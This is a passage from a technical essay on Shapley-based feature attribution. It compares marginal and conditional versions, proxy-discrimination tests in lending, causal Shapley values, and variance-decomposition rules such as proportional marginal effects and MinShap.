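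Any two of the conditions can hold together. Both versions keep the sum, and each meets one other condition: the marginal version gives zero to unread inputs, and the conditional version gives agreeing models equal scores. A rule that drops the sum can meet the other two conditions if it scores each input by f(x) − E[ f(X) | all inputs but X_i ], the part of the output that the other inputs could not predict. Both copies then score zero. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) questions why importance should be expected to add up.

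If every combination of input values occurs, models that agree on all the data are the same function, and the marginal version meets all three conditions. A milder conflict remains when inputs nearly match. Miroshnikov and colleagues take two close readings of the same quantity, an independent third input, and the models

f = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and all inputs average zero. The models' predictions barely differ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the marginal score of X₂ falls from x₂ to zero, while its conditional score stays close to x₂ throughout. At α = 1 the model does not read X₂ at all.

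Two published results closely resemble the three-way conflict. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, take a model that ignores some input and change its output to zero outside a chosen region. The new model agrees with the old one inside the region, but it may read the ignored input to determine where the region ends. They conclude that a zero score would be misleading, in effect choosing equal scores over zero for unread inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. Its short proof also starts from the existence of many models that fit the data equally well, but it concerns rankings, not the scores of two given functions.

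### What the compromises give up

Several proposals lie between the two versions. The table shows which conditions they meet at their best, when the chosen region contains exactly the cases that occur and the groups are independent of one another.

| Method | Zero for unread inputs | Equal scores for agreeing models | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditional | No | Yes | Yes |
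| Joint baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Manifold restriction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known dependencies | No | If the rules exclude every impossible case | Yes |
| Grouping | For whole groups only | Yes | Yes |

**Joint baseline.** Yeh and colleagues fill in left-out inputs from a reference case x′ and multiply the model's output by the density p, which measures how common the resulting combination is:

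v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) · p(x_S, x′_rest).

This method gives impossible combinations a value of zero, so tampering with the model's output on them doesn't affect the scores. In the census experiment, its score for sex barely changed. But the scores now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), and an input the model doesn't use gets zero only if the density doesn't vary with it either. If the two inputs are copies, the model is x₁, and the reference case is (0, 0), then the value at (1, 1) is 0 until both inputs are known, when it becomes 1/2. Each copy gets 1/4, although the model uses only one of them and its output rises by 1.

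Taufiq and colleagues show that the fault does not depend on correlation between inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal and the model is exp(x₁²/2), multiplying the model's output by the density cancels the dependence on x₁, so the product varies only with x₂. The method then gives all the credit to x₂, which the model does not use, and none to x₁. Yeh and colleagues' test on 50 photographs is consistent with this diagnosis. Deleting the pixels their method ranked highest reduced the product of output and density faster than deleting those ranked highest by a standard baseline method, but it reduced the output itself more slowly.

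In manifold restriction, Taufiq and colleagues keep the marginal calculation but discard every combination of input values that falls outside a region around the data. When two inputs are exact copies, only matching pairs remain, so each copy gets half the credit, as in the conditional version. When two inputs agree 80 per cent of the time, every combination occurs in the data, so none is discarded and the scores are the same as the marginal ones. Correlation therefore affects the scores only if it leaves some combinations outside the region.

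They prove that an input the model doesn't read scores zero if the region lets each input take any value in its own range, regardless of the others. This guarantee is of little use here, because if such a region contains all the data, it also contains every combination of the inputs' observed values, and the method is then the same as the marginal version.

In a simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used a model that returned X₁ and did not use X₂, an input whose correlation with X₁ was 0.85. X₂ got the larger score in 4 per cent of 500 cases under their method, in more than 30 per cent under the conditional version and in none under the marginal version. They then made the model depend strongly on X₂ outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. After this change, X₂ got the larger score in more than half of the cases under the marginal version but in only about 10 per cent under their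 method. They count the marginal result as an error because they compare it with the original model. But the altered model does use X₂, so the marginal version described it correctly. Their comparison is valid only if behaviour outside the region should not count.

Databases often contain columns that determine other columns. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) extracts these rules and excludes combinations of values that break them. For example, if age determines life stage, fixing an applicant's age at 35 means life stage must be "middle". For one rejected applicant, the marginal method ranked life stage first with a score of 0.23, and RelShap reduced that score to zero.

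Their controlled test used a model that depended on age alone in valid cases and on life stage only in invalid ones. The marginal method broke the rule in 31.8 per cent of its coalitions, an estimated conditional version in 4.8 per cent, manifold restriction in 5.1 per cent and RelShap in none. RelShap always ranked age above life stage, while each of the other methods sometimes reversed the order. An exact rule excludes impossible cases more reliably than an estimated distribution does. However, this test has the same built-in bias as the one above, because the model does use life stage in invalid cases.

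Lee and colleagues warn that the zero for life stage need not generalise. This is because, under their definition, when only life stage is known, the valid mixtures contain only ages from that stage, so life stage can change the expected output of a model that uses only age. When each of two columns determines the other, they share the credit as two copies of the same column would.

An optional setting that traces rows back to the original database carries a further risk. If only one applicant is 35, knowing the age also determines that person's employment and total transactions. Age then gets credit for everything that identifies the applicant, as happened with the unique measurements in the diabetes data. Rules that hold only by chance in a small dataset can cause a similar problem.

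Miroshnikov and colleagues put dependent inputs into groups and treat each group as one player. If the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional versions give each group the same score. The pair of copies then gets the full x₁ − E[X₁] under both the model x₁ and the model x₂. In the earlier coin models, treating B and its copy as one player restores the scores that A and B had before the copy existed. Adding up the individual scores does not restore them, but Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the sums for the two versions match if the model is a sum of separate functions of the groups.

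Grouping also reduces the computation, because the number of coalitions depends on the number of groups. But real groups are rarely fully independent, and the method avoids the conflict only by not dividing a group's score among its members. Dividing it would again require choosing between the two versions. For the moving company, an auditor could group recorded gender with lifting ability and get a stable score for the pair, but that score would not show which of the two the hiring system uses.

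## Proxies for an attribute the model does not use

Many lenders and employers leave race, sex and other protected attributes out of their models, but the remaining inputs can carry the same information. Redlining is the classic case. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a housing lender that excludes race from its decisions but uses the applicant's postcode, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city.

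People who object to such a lender may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. One is that the model reads race, so that changing the recorded race alone would change some decisions. Another is that the model's output is correlated with race. The third is that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, meaning that postcode affects the decision because of what it reveals about race.

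| Case | Reads the attribute | Output correlated with it | Uses a stand-in for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex | Yes | No | No |
| Moving company that hires on lifting ability | No | Yes | No |
| Redlining by postcode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Masked redlining | No | No | Yes |

The first row assumes that the disease is equally common in men and women. The last row adapts an example from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). A bank offers loans to people in mostly white postcodes if they express high interest, and to people in mostly black postcodes if they express low interest. If half of each group expresses high interest, the approval rates are equal. But the bank is still sorting applicants by race, and the black applicants who get offers are those least likely to accept them.

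The word "proxy" is used both for inputs that correlate with an attribute and for inputs that stand in for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies it to any input that correlates with a protected attribute. The US Federal Reserve's narrower definition, cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), requires the input to predict the outcome only through its association with the group. The paper objects that this makes an input's status as a proxy depend on the particular outcome. But whether an input counts as a stand-in should depend on the outcome. A postcode may predict flood claims because of where the river runs, and past loan approvals only because of who lives there.

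### A score for an attribute outside the model

Suppose a lender's model uses only the length of an applicant's credit history, Z, and returns it as the score. The protected attribute is age, A. Z and A are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation r.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| v, only Z known | z | z |
| v, only A known | 0 | ra |
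| v, both known | z | z |
| Attribution to Z | z | z − ra/2 |
| Attribution to A | 0 | ra/2 |

The earlier formula for correlated inputs the model does not use applies here, with a weight of 1 on Z. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8, and an applicant's age is one standard deviation below average while their credit history is half a standard deviation above. The score is 0.5, and the marginal version gives all of it to credit history. The conditional version gives 0.9 to credit history and −0.4 to age, because a young applicant is expected to have a short history.

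An auditor who knows the ages of a sample of applicants can add age as an extra player even if the lender's table has no age column, and age gets the same attribution, ra/2. This works because the conditional calculation needs only the model's outputs and the joint distribution of age and credit history, and a model that ignores age gives the same outputs whether or not it receives age.

Conditional scores can also detect masked redlining. Suppose postcode reveals race perfectly and applicants divide evenly between the two racial groups. Race alone does not help to predict the bank's decision, so comparing approval rates by race would not reveal the redlining. But race and expressed interest together determine the decision. As in the earlier XOR example, an approved applicant's race gets 1/12, postcode 1/12 and interest 1/3.

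### Two explanations for the same score

A non-zero conditional score does not show why the model uses credit history. Suppose repayment follows the rule

Y = bZ + cA + noise.

A lender who fits a linear model to credit history alone gets a weight of b + cr, because credit history picks up part of the effect of age. With r = 0.8, the weight is 1 if b = 1 and c = 0, so that credit history matters for its own sake. The weight is also 1 if b = 0 and c = 1.25, so that only age matters and credit history predicts repayment only because it reveals age. The model is the same in both cases, and so is the conditional score of age, ra/2, because its calculation does not use Y. The score can therefore show that credit history is associated with age, but not that it is a stand-in for age.

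An auditor needs data on the outcome to tell the two cases apart. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a paper on insurance, describes a test that fits one regression without the protected attribute and another with it. If adding the attribute shifts the weight of the suspected input, that is evidence that the input was acting as a proxy. In the example, adding age leaves the weight of credit history at 1 in the first case and reduces it to 0 in the second. The paper connects this test to a New York requirement that insurers show that their variables do not serve as proxies that may result in unlawful discrimination. According to the paper, being able to predict the attribute from the suspected input is weaker evidence, which establishes only a potential for proxy discrimination.

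The regression test doesn't settle whether credit history was standing in for age itself. If both regressions omit income, and income rises with age, credit history may have been standing in for income instead, and its weight would still shift.

A conditional score of zero can mislead too, because it reflects only the average output. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed reading a SHAP score close to zero for the protected attribute as demographic parity, meaning that the output is statistically independent of the attribute. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The model returns X₁, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the protected attribute is the square of X₁. The model does not use the attribute, so the attribute's marginal score is zero. Its conditional score is also zero for every input, because the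 average output is 0 in both groups. But the outputs are −1 and 1 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other, so they are not independent of the attribute.

If a lender approved every score above 1.5, it would approve half of one group and nobody in the other. An auditor could detect this disparity by explaining the decision instead of the score, which gives the attribute 1/8 in the first group and −1/8 in the second. For a yes-or-no output, the average determines the whole distribution, so conditional attributions of zero in every case do imply independence.

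Mougan and colleagues instead train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from the scores of the other inputs. If it does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups differently. This test can detect differences that cancel out in the predictions. In one of their examples, the model adds two inputs, which average 2 and −2 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but the scores of the individual inputs do not.

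Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that better-than-chance prediction by the inspector proves that the model treats groups differently. This does not prove that the model uses an input as a stand-in for group membership. In the lending example, the marginal score of credit history is the credit history itself, so the inspector would be predicting age from credit history, and it would succeed whether or not credit history matters for its own sake.

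### Indirect influence

Adler and colleagues deliberately give credit to attributes that a model does not use. To estimate an attribute's indirect influence, they alter the other inputs as little as possible until the attribute cannot be predicted from them. Then they run the original model on the altered data and measure how far its accuracy falls.

For a numerical input and an attribute with a few categories, the method replaces each person's value based on their rank within their group. Someone at the 70th percentile of their group gets the median of the groups' 70th percentiles. The groups then have identical distributions of that input, but people keep their order within each group. An auditor must first divide a numerical attribute such as age into bands. Because the method alters one input at a time, combinations of inputs may still reveal the attribute, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge.

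In the lending example, with very narrow age bands, the altered credit history is z − ra, which is how long the history is compared with others of the same age. The young applicant's score rises from 0.5 to 1.3. The original score minus the altered score is ra, twice the conditional Shapley value of age, because the Shapley value averages over both orders and age adds nothing when it comes second. An auditor with repayment records can also check whether the altered history still predicts repayment, which it does if credit history matters for its own sake but not if it only reveals age.

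Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 artificial cases whose inputs included a row number, twice that number and its negative. A decision tree that used only the row number classified every case correctly. Obscuring the row number reduced its accuracy to 50 per cent, and obscuring either of the unused copies reduced it to 53 per cent. An older method, which scrambles inputs at random, assigned the copies no influence. On census data, a decision tree kept 65 per cent of its original predictions when they obscured education, whether recorded as a category or as a number. With the older method, it kept 98 per cent for the category and 92 per cent for the number.

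Conditional Shapley values follow the same principle, as Kumar and colleagues point out, but they are difficult to calculate. An exact calculation for d players requires 2^d distributions, so a model with 20 inputs needs about a million, and adding age as a player doubles the number. The analyst also has to estimate relationships in the data that the model may never have learned.

The scores also depend on which columns count as players, as in the example where one coin had a copy. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that two fairness audits of the same function can disagree. In the lending example, credit history scores 0.5 when it is the only player and 0.9 when age is also a player.

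### Proxy use inside the program

Datta and colleagues (2017) look for proxies among a program's intermediate results. A program has "proxy use" of an attribute if one of these results is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the output. In masked redlining, the intermediate result is whether the postcode is mostly white.

They measure association on a scale from 0, for independence, to 1, for a perfect match:

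1 − ( H(X | A) + H(A | X) ) / H(X, A),

where X is the intermediate result, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula requires each to predict the other. Suppose a bank approves people from one mostly white postcode and one mostly black one. The full postcode predicts race, but the bank's test of the postcode does not, so there is no proxy use. To measure influence, they replace a person's intermediate result with that of a randomly chosen person and record how often the decision changes. Their algorithm checks every expression in the program and reports those that exceed a threshold on both measures.

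They also prove that no definition of "use" based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet all four of these reasonable requirements. First, a model whose output depends on the attribute as an input must count as using it. Second, the model must still count as using the attribute if that input is replaced with a calculation that always recovers it. Third, adding or removing an input the model does not read must not change whether it counts as using the attribute. Fourth, a model whose inputs are independent of the attribute must not count as using it.

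An example with three coins shows the conflict. Let U and A be independent fair coins, and let V be 1 when they differ. A model that returns 1 when A and V differ uses A. But A is also 1 exactly when U and V differ, so we can replace A in the model with a calculation from U and V. The rewritten function reduces to U, which is independent of A. As in the earlier conflict over attributions, the two models, the original and the one that returns U, agree on every input that can occur. Datta and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting their definition depend on how the program is written.

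In a test on census data, researchers removed gender and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree's first branch tested relationship status, which in these data includes the values "husband" and "wife", and the algorithm flagged it as a proxy for gender. The researchers also examined the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US court case about 118 firefighters. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with race, while its branches for the two ranks had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. A model trained without gender on 125 Japanese credit applications had an association of 0.005 with gender overall, but its test of whether the applicant was jobless had an association of 0.020.

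Joblessness may be a legitimate reason to refuse credit, and Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to people. Their definition covers any influential step that matches the attribute, regardless of why the step helps to predict the outcome. In the lending example, it would treat credit history the same way in both cases. Applying the definition also requires access to the program's code, and a determined adversary could write the code to evade it.

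### Adding causal knowledge

Two variants of the Shapley value use knowledge of cause and effect in the population the data describe. *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom and keeps the conditional value function. Its main version averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Rozenfeld's causal scores for income and rent followed the same rule.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep every order and change the value function to

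v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Here the intervention changes a characteristic of the applicants themselves, not just the program's inputs, so it can also change whatever that characteristic affects. For example, setting someone's age changes the expected length of their credit history if age affects credit history, but not if the two are correlated only because of a common cause.

The score of the unread attribute A then depends on the causal story, and Z gets the rest of z.

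| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric score of A | Causal score of A |
|---|---|---|
| A affects Z | ra | ra/2 |
| Z affects A | 0 | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | ra/2 | 0 |
| A and Z affect each other | ra/2 | ra/2 |

For the young applicant, ra is −0.8 and ra/2 is −0.4. With age, only the first row is plausible, because a longer credit history doesn't make an applicant older. The causal relationship between race and postcode is harder to decide. One auditor may say that an applicant's race affected where they could live, and another that family history determined both. The causal score of race is non-zero on the first account and zero on the second, although the model and the data are the same.

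Asymmetric and causal Shapley values both require an estimate of the joint distribution and a partial ordering of the attributes by cause and effect. Causal values also require a decision about whether attributes at the same level of that ordering are linked by a common cause or by mutual influence.

Errors in this knowledge can matter a great deal. Heskes and colleagues take a model that returns the XOR of two independent fair coins. When the output is 1, each coin gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first coin affects the second, even if the effect has zero strength, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal scores stay the same. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric values to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

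*Asymmetric Shapley values* also proposes a test for unfair discrimination. The analyst names "resolving variables", through which a protected attribute may legitimately affect the output, and places them before the attribute in every order. In simulated college admissions, women applied more often to a competitive department, and in one version of the data men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. With department placed before gender, gender's score was clearly positive in that version and zero in the version without referrals.

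The network in that test took gender as an input. If a model does not use the protected attribute and the analyst declares all its inputs legitimate, the attribute always scores zero, because it is added after the inputs have fixed the output. In the lending example, age scores zero if the analyst accepts credit history as a resolving variable, so the result depends on a judgement the analyst has to make beforehand.

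The same paper computed asymmetric scores for a network that predicted income from census data, placing age, sex, race and native country before eight other inputs. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3 per cent of accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

Causal knowledge of this kind can show that an attribute affects the output through another input, which a correlation alone would not show, but it cannot establish that the model uses that input as a stand-in for the attribute. If age lengthens credit histories, the causal score of age is ra/2 whether credit history predicts repayment in its own right or only because it reveals age.

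### Recent tests for proxy discrimination

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses logic to show a similar limit. It proves that, under its definition, a variable can be a proxy only if the analyst's background knowledge mentions the protected attribute. An analyst therefore cannot identify a proxy from the model's rules alone.

*FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for testing neural networks for bias, reports that race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 on census data, yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 56 per cent of the other's rate. The paper suggests that race influenced the predictions through correlated inputs and calls this a form of proxy discrimination. Predictions can therefore differ by race even when the model hardly relies on the recorded value, but these figures don't show whether any of the correlated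 inputs was a stand-in for race.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal analysis of US mortgage data. SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race in a classifier that used race as an input. The causal analysis estimated that race had a direct effect of 1.9 points on denials and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through factors such as credit score and debt relative to income. These figures need not match, because SHAP describes the fitted classifier while the causal estimates describe mortgage decisions, though the paper presents the gap as a failure of SHAP. Heskes and colleagues also explain that marginal scores can represent only direct effects, so such scores would leave out the 6.1 points by design.

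*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) trains an "attacker" model to predict an applicant's gender from the inputs that remain after gender is removed, then uses SHAP to find which inputs the attacker relies on most. Those inputs could serve as proxies for gender, but the scores describe only the attacker, and the credit model may give the inputs little or no weight. An auditor would have to check their influence on the credit model separately, and according to *The Attribution Impossibility*, the result can change from one training run to the next when inputs are collinear.

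## Allocation rules that give redundant inputs zero

Conditional Shapley values credit an input the model does not use in orderings where it is added before the inputs it helps to predict. Several other rules use the same conditional expectations, and so never run the model on impossible cases, but divide the credit differently. Like Shapley effects, these rules divide an output's variance over a whole dataset among the inputs. They do not apply directly to single predictions because they require that no input ever makes a negative contribution.

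### The exclusion property

Statisticians met the problem when dividing a linear regression's R², the fraction of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among its inputs. The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, adds the inputs to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R². *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) identifies this measure as the Shapley value of R².

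An importance measure has the exclusion property if it always gives zero importance to an input whose coefficient is zero. LMG lacks this property because, as in Shapley's joke, such an input can still raise R² if it enters the regression before a correlated input with a nonzero coefficient.

Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) has the exclusion property, meaning that it gives zero to inputs with zero coefficients. Like the Shapley value, it averages over the orders in which inputs enter the model, but it uses the data to weight those orders unequally. All the weight goes to orders in which the inputs with zero coefficients enter last, when they have nothing left to explain. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, compares PMVD and the Shapley value as the main competitors. Huettner and Sunder, in *Axiomatic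 arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen*, prefer the Shapley value because of its axioms. No rule can satisfy both the four Shapley axioms and the exclusion property, because the axioms allow only the Shapley value, which lacks that property.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues extended PMVD from linear regression to models of any form. Their method, proportional marginal effects, has three steps.

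The first is to value a set of inputs by what the analyst loses by removing it:

w(S) = v(N) − v(N without S),

where N is the set of all inputs and v is the variance that a set explains. An unread input has a loss of zero, whatever it correlates with. This step alone changes nothing, because the Shapley value is the same for w as for v.

The second step is to weight the orders in which the inputs could be removed. The weight of an order is proportional to

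1 / ( w(first input) × w(first two inputs) × … × w(all inputs) ),

so orders that begin with cheap removals count for more. In the third step, each input's score is the weighted average of what its removal adds to the loss.

With two inputs, the score of X₁ comes to

w(N) × w(X₁) / ( w(X₁) + w(X₂) ),

whereas the Shapley value is

w(X₁) + ½ ( w(N) − w(X₁) − w(X₂) ).

The first rule divides the total in proportion to the two losses. The second gives each input its own loss and splits the remainder equally.

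Suppose a model returns X₁ and ignores X₂, and the two inputs have correlation ρ. The loss from removing X₁ is 1 − ρ², because X₂ can still explain ρ² of the variance. Removing X₂ causes no loss, so X₁ gets all the credit unless ρ is 1 or −1.

With more inputs, a loss of zero would make the weights infinite. Herin and colleagues replace every zero with the same small number ε and let ε shrink to zero. In the limit, only the orders that begin with the longest run of zero-loss removals have any weight.

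In the earlier model X₁ + X₂, the total variance is 2, and the unread input X₃ has correlation ρ with X₁ alone. X₃ is the only input that can be removed first without raising the loss, so only the orders that start with X₃ count. Removing either of the other inputs next raises the loss from 0 to 1, and removing the last raises it from 1 to 2. X₁ and X₂ therefore each get half of the variance, and X₃ gets none.

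| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ (unread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 1/2 − ρ²/4 | 1/2 | ρ²/4 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Proportional marginal effects also give very little credit to an input that the model barely uses. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* includes an example in which X₃ has a weight of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Its Shapley effect is 20 per cent of the variance, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.00005 per cent. If a linear model has two standardised, jointly normal inputs with weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, the losses from removing them are β₁²(1 − ρ²) and β₂²(1 − ρ²). The credit therefore divides in the ratio β₁² to β₂², whatever the correlation.

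Proportional marginal effects also differ from Shapley effects when no input is redundant. If a model returns X₁ + X₁X₂ and the inputs are independent and standard normal, the Shapley effects of X₁ and X₂ are 3/4 and 1/4, but the proportional marginal effects are 2/3 and 1/3. The scores differ because only the Shapley rule splits the variance from the interaction equally.

### Exact copies

If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, removing either one loses no information, and the two-input formula contains 0/0. Replacing each zero with ε gives each input a share of ε/(ε + ε), which is one half however small ε is. The general formula of Herin and colleagues gives the same answer. So the input the model does not read gets nothing at a correlation of 0.9999 but half of the variance at a correlation of 1.

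The jump occurs because a/(a + b) has no single limit as a and b both approach zero. At every correlation below 1, the loss b from removing the unread input is zero, so the fraction stays at 1 however small a becomes. At a correlation of exactly 1, the method treats a and b as equal. The 2026 paper on inclusive effects points out that Herin and colleagues' extension to zero losses is discontinuous at such games, although they call it continuous.

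No other choice of scores for exact copies would remove the jump. If one model returns X₁ and another returns X₂, then at any correlation below 1, all the credit goes to X₁ in the first model and to X₂ in the second. At a correlation of 1, the two models agree on every real case, so any rule based on conditional expectations must give them the same scores, and at least one model's scores must jump.

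Near-copies are also a practical problem, because a ratio of two tiny losses is very sensitive to estimation error. At a correlation of 0.99, the true losses are about 0.02 for the input the model reads and 0 for the one it doesn't. If an analyst estimated the unread input's loss as 0.01, that input would get a third of the credit.

Herin and colleagues exclude copies by assuming that no input is a function of the others, but this is not quite enough to guarantee zero for unread inputs. Suppose a model reads an applicant's postcode and returns 1 for addresses in one city, and the table also lists a telephone area code that always reveals the city. If every city has several postcodes and several area codes, neither code determines the other. Yet either can be removed without losing information about the model's output, so the unread area code gets half of the credit. The guarantee requires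 a single largest set of inputs that can be removed together without losing such information. Here there are two, one containing the postcode and the other the area code.

When some inputs are functions of others, an input the model never reads can even get all the credit. Suppose a model calculates body mass index from height and weight and bases its output on that alone, ignoring a column in the table that already contains the index. Height and weight can both be removed without losing information about the output if the index column stays, but no other pair can. Only the orders that remove height and weight first count, so the index column gets all the credit.

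### Applications to simulation models

*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) applied both rules to a simulation of the first COVID-19 wave in France with nine uncertain inputs, some of them strongly correlated. For the total number of reported cases, the probability that an infection causes mild or no symptoms had a Shapley effect of 32 per cent and a proportional marginal effect of 88 per cent. The corresponding figures for the date social distancing took effect were 13 per cent and 0.5 per cent. For the peak number of patients in intensive care, the two rules gave similar rankings.

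The simulation uses the date of social distancing even though the date has a small score. The small score means only that little of the variation in reported cases depends on the date once the other inputs are known.

The same paper has a clearer example in a formula for the radiation dose from CT scans. The dose is proportional to one input, the X-ray tube's current multiplied by the exposure time. For the bone-marrow dose in scans of the abdomen and pelvis, this input ranked third of eight by Shapley effect, with 14 per cent, and last by proportional marginal effect, with 3 per cent. It had no correlation with the other inputs, so Foucault and colleagues attribute the difference to how the rules divide interactions. Estimation error may also have contributed, since the same results include a Shapley effect of −2.6 per cent and true Shapley effects cannot be negative.

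Foucault and colleagues call the two rules complementary, and Herin and colleagues recommend using them together. If an input has a clearly nonzero Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, it carries information about the output that other inputs already supply, but neither value shows whether the model uses that input.

### Proportional inclusive marginal effects

Calculating proportional marginal effects requires a loss for every set of inputs, or about a thousand sets for ten inputs. Noise in the data also keeps the estimated losses of useless inputs from being exactly zero. The October 2026 paper on proportional inclusive marginal effects (PRIME) deals with both problems by selecting inputs first. PRIME adds inputs one at a time while the estimated gain exceeds an allowance for noise, then removes any input whose loss falls within that allowance. It calculates proportional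 marginal effects for the remaining inputs and gives the others zero.

In the main simulation, the outcome depended on five of ten inputs, and each of the other five was a proxy for one of those. With a correlation of 0.9, the exact Shapley effects give the proxies 37 per cent of the credit in total, and the proportional rule gives them none. Estimates of both from the same calculations on 100 cases, without selecting inputs first, gave the proxies 39 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. PRIME's average error at that sample size was 0.10, where 1 would mean that all the credit went to the wrong inputs. An existing program for proportional marginal effects had an error of 0.75, and its individual scores ranged from −2.6 to 3.8.

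PRIME can wrongly give a relevant input zero credit, because every input that isn't selected gets zero. In two simulated settings with a suppressor, the forward search found every relevant input in only 72 per cent of runs in one and 68 per cent in the other. In another test, the outcome was a function of eight inputs hidden among 500. The selection never kept all eight and typically kept five inputs in total, although the average amount of misplaced credit was small. The theory behind the search also assumes that whenever relevant inputs are missing, adding at least one of them by itself improves the prediction. If the outcome is the product of two independent inputs that average zero, neither improves the prediction alone, so the search may find neither.

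PRIME's guarantee requires a unique smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as the full set, so it doesn't hold when two inputs are exact copies. The selection keeps one copy and gives it all the credit, but the choice need not depend on which copy the model uses.

### Dropping one input at a time

A simpler rule scores an input only by the loss from removing it while keeping all the others. Dividing this score by the variance gives the input's total Sobol' index. Statisticians who retrain the model without the input call the method LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

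The drop-one score is zero exactly when an input is redundant, and it needs no weights or orders. Two exact copies both score zero, which is correct for each copy separately but does not mean an analyst can remove both. In the earlier thermometer example, each reading scores zero, but removing both would lose all the information. An auditor who uses drop-one scores therefore needs to test groups of related inputs as well as single ones.

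The scores also do not add up to the variance. Their total is too low when inputs are copies of each other, and can be too high when inputs interact. For example, if a model returns the XOR of two fair coins, removing either coin loses all the variance, so the scores add up to 200 per cent of it.

### MinShap

The April 2026 paper *MinShap* adds inputs in the same orders as the Shapley value, but scores each input by the smallest amount it contributes in any order instead of the average. In the earlier chain, X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and the model returns X₃. The table shows how much variance each input explains when it is added.

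| Order of arrival | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs that the model doesn't read now score zero. X₃ scores only 1, although the output's variance is 3, because the first two inputs together can explain the remaining 2.

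A redundant input always gets a MinShap score of zero, because it contributes nothing when it is added last. An input that scores zero is guaranteed to be redundant only under an assumption called null monotonicity, which means that if an input adds nothing to a set, it still adds nothing when more inputs join that set. If that holds, MinShap and the drop-one score give zero to exactly the same inputs.

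Suppressors and XOR violate the assumption. In the earlier model X₁ − X₂, where X₂ carries only the disturbance, X₂ contributes nothing when added first and half of the variance when added second. Its MinShap score is therefore zero, although the model relies on it. If a model returns the XOR of two fair coins, both coins score zero even though they are the only inputs the model uses.

The paper derives null monotonicity by assuming that the outcome causes none of the inputs and that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal structure instead of a coincidence. The proof misses a case that can arise when a cause of the outcome is unmeasured. Suppose the outcome depends on a cause Z, and X₁ is the sum of Z and X₂. X₂ alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but it does once X₁ is known. If Z is among the inputs, the result still holds, because X₂ adds nothing once all the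 other inputs are known. If Z wasn't measured, X₂ gets a MinShap score of zero even though dropping it makes predictions worse.

In practice, the method samples some of the orders and selects an input if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds an allowance for noise. The paper tested this on four simulated models with 20 inputs and 3,000 cases. MinShap selected the relevant inputs more accurately than LOCO, which tended to select too many. Its selections were also more consistent between runs, with agreement of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. Repeating LOCO on many subsamples removed most of its disadvantage but took longer. When the sample was small or many inputs were relevant, MinShap missed too many relevant inputs, and LOCO did better.

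On California housing data, MinShap with random forests kept only income, latitude and longitude. Prediction error with these three inputs was 8 per cent higher than with the seven that LOCO chose, so at least some of the discarded inputs were useful.

### Which Shapley axioms the rules keep

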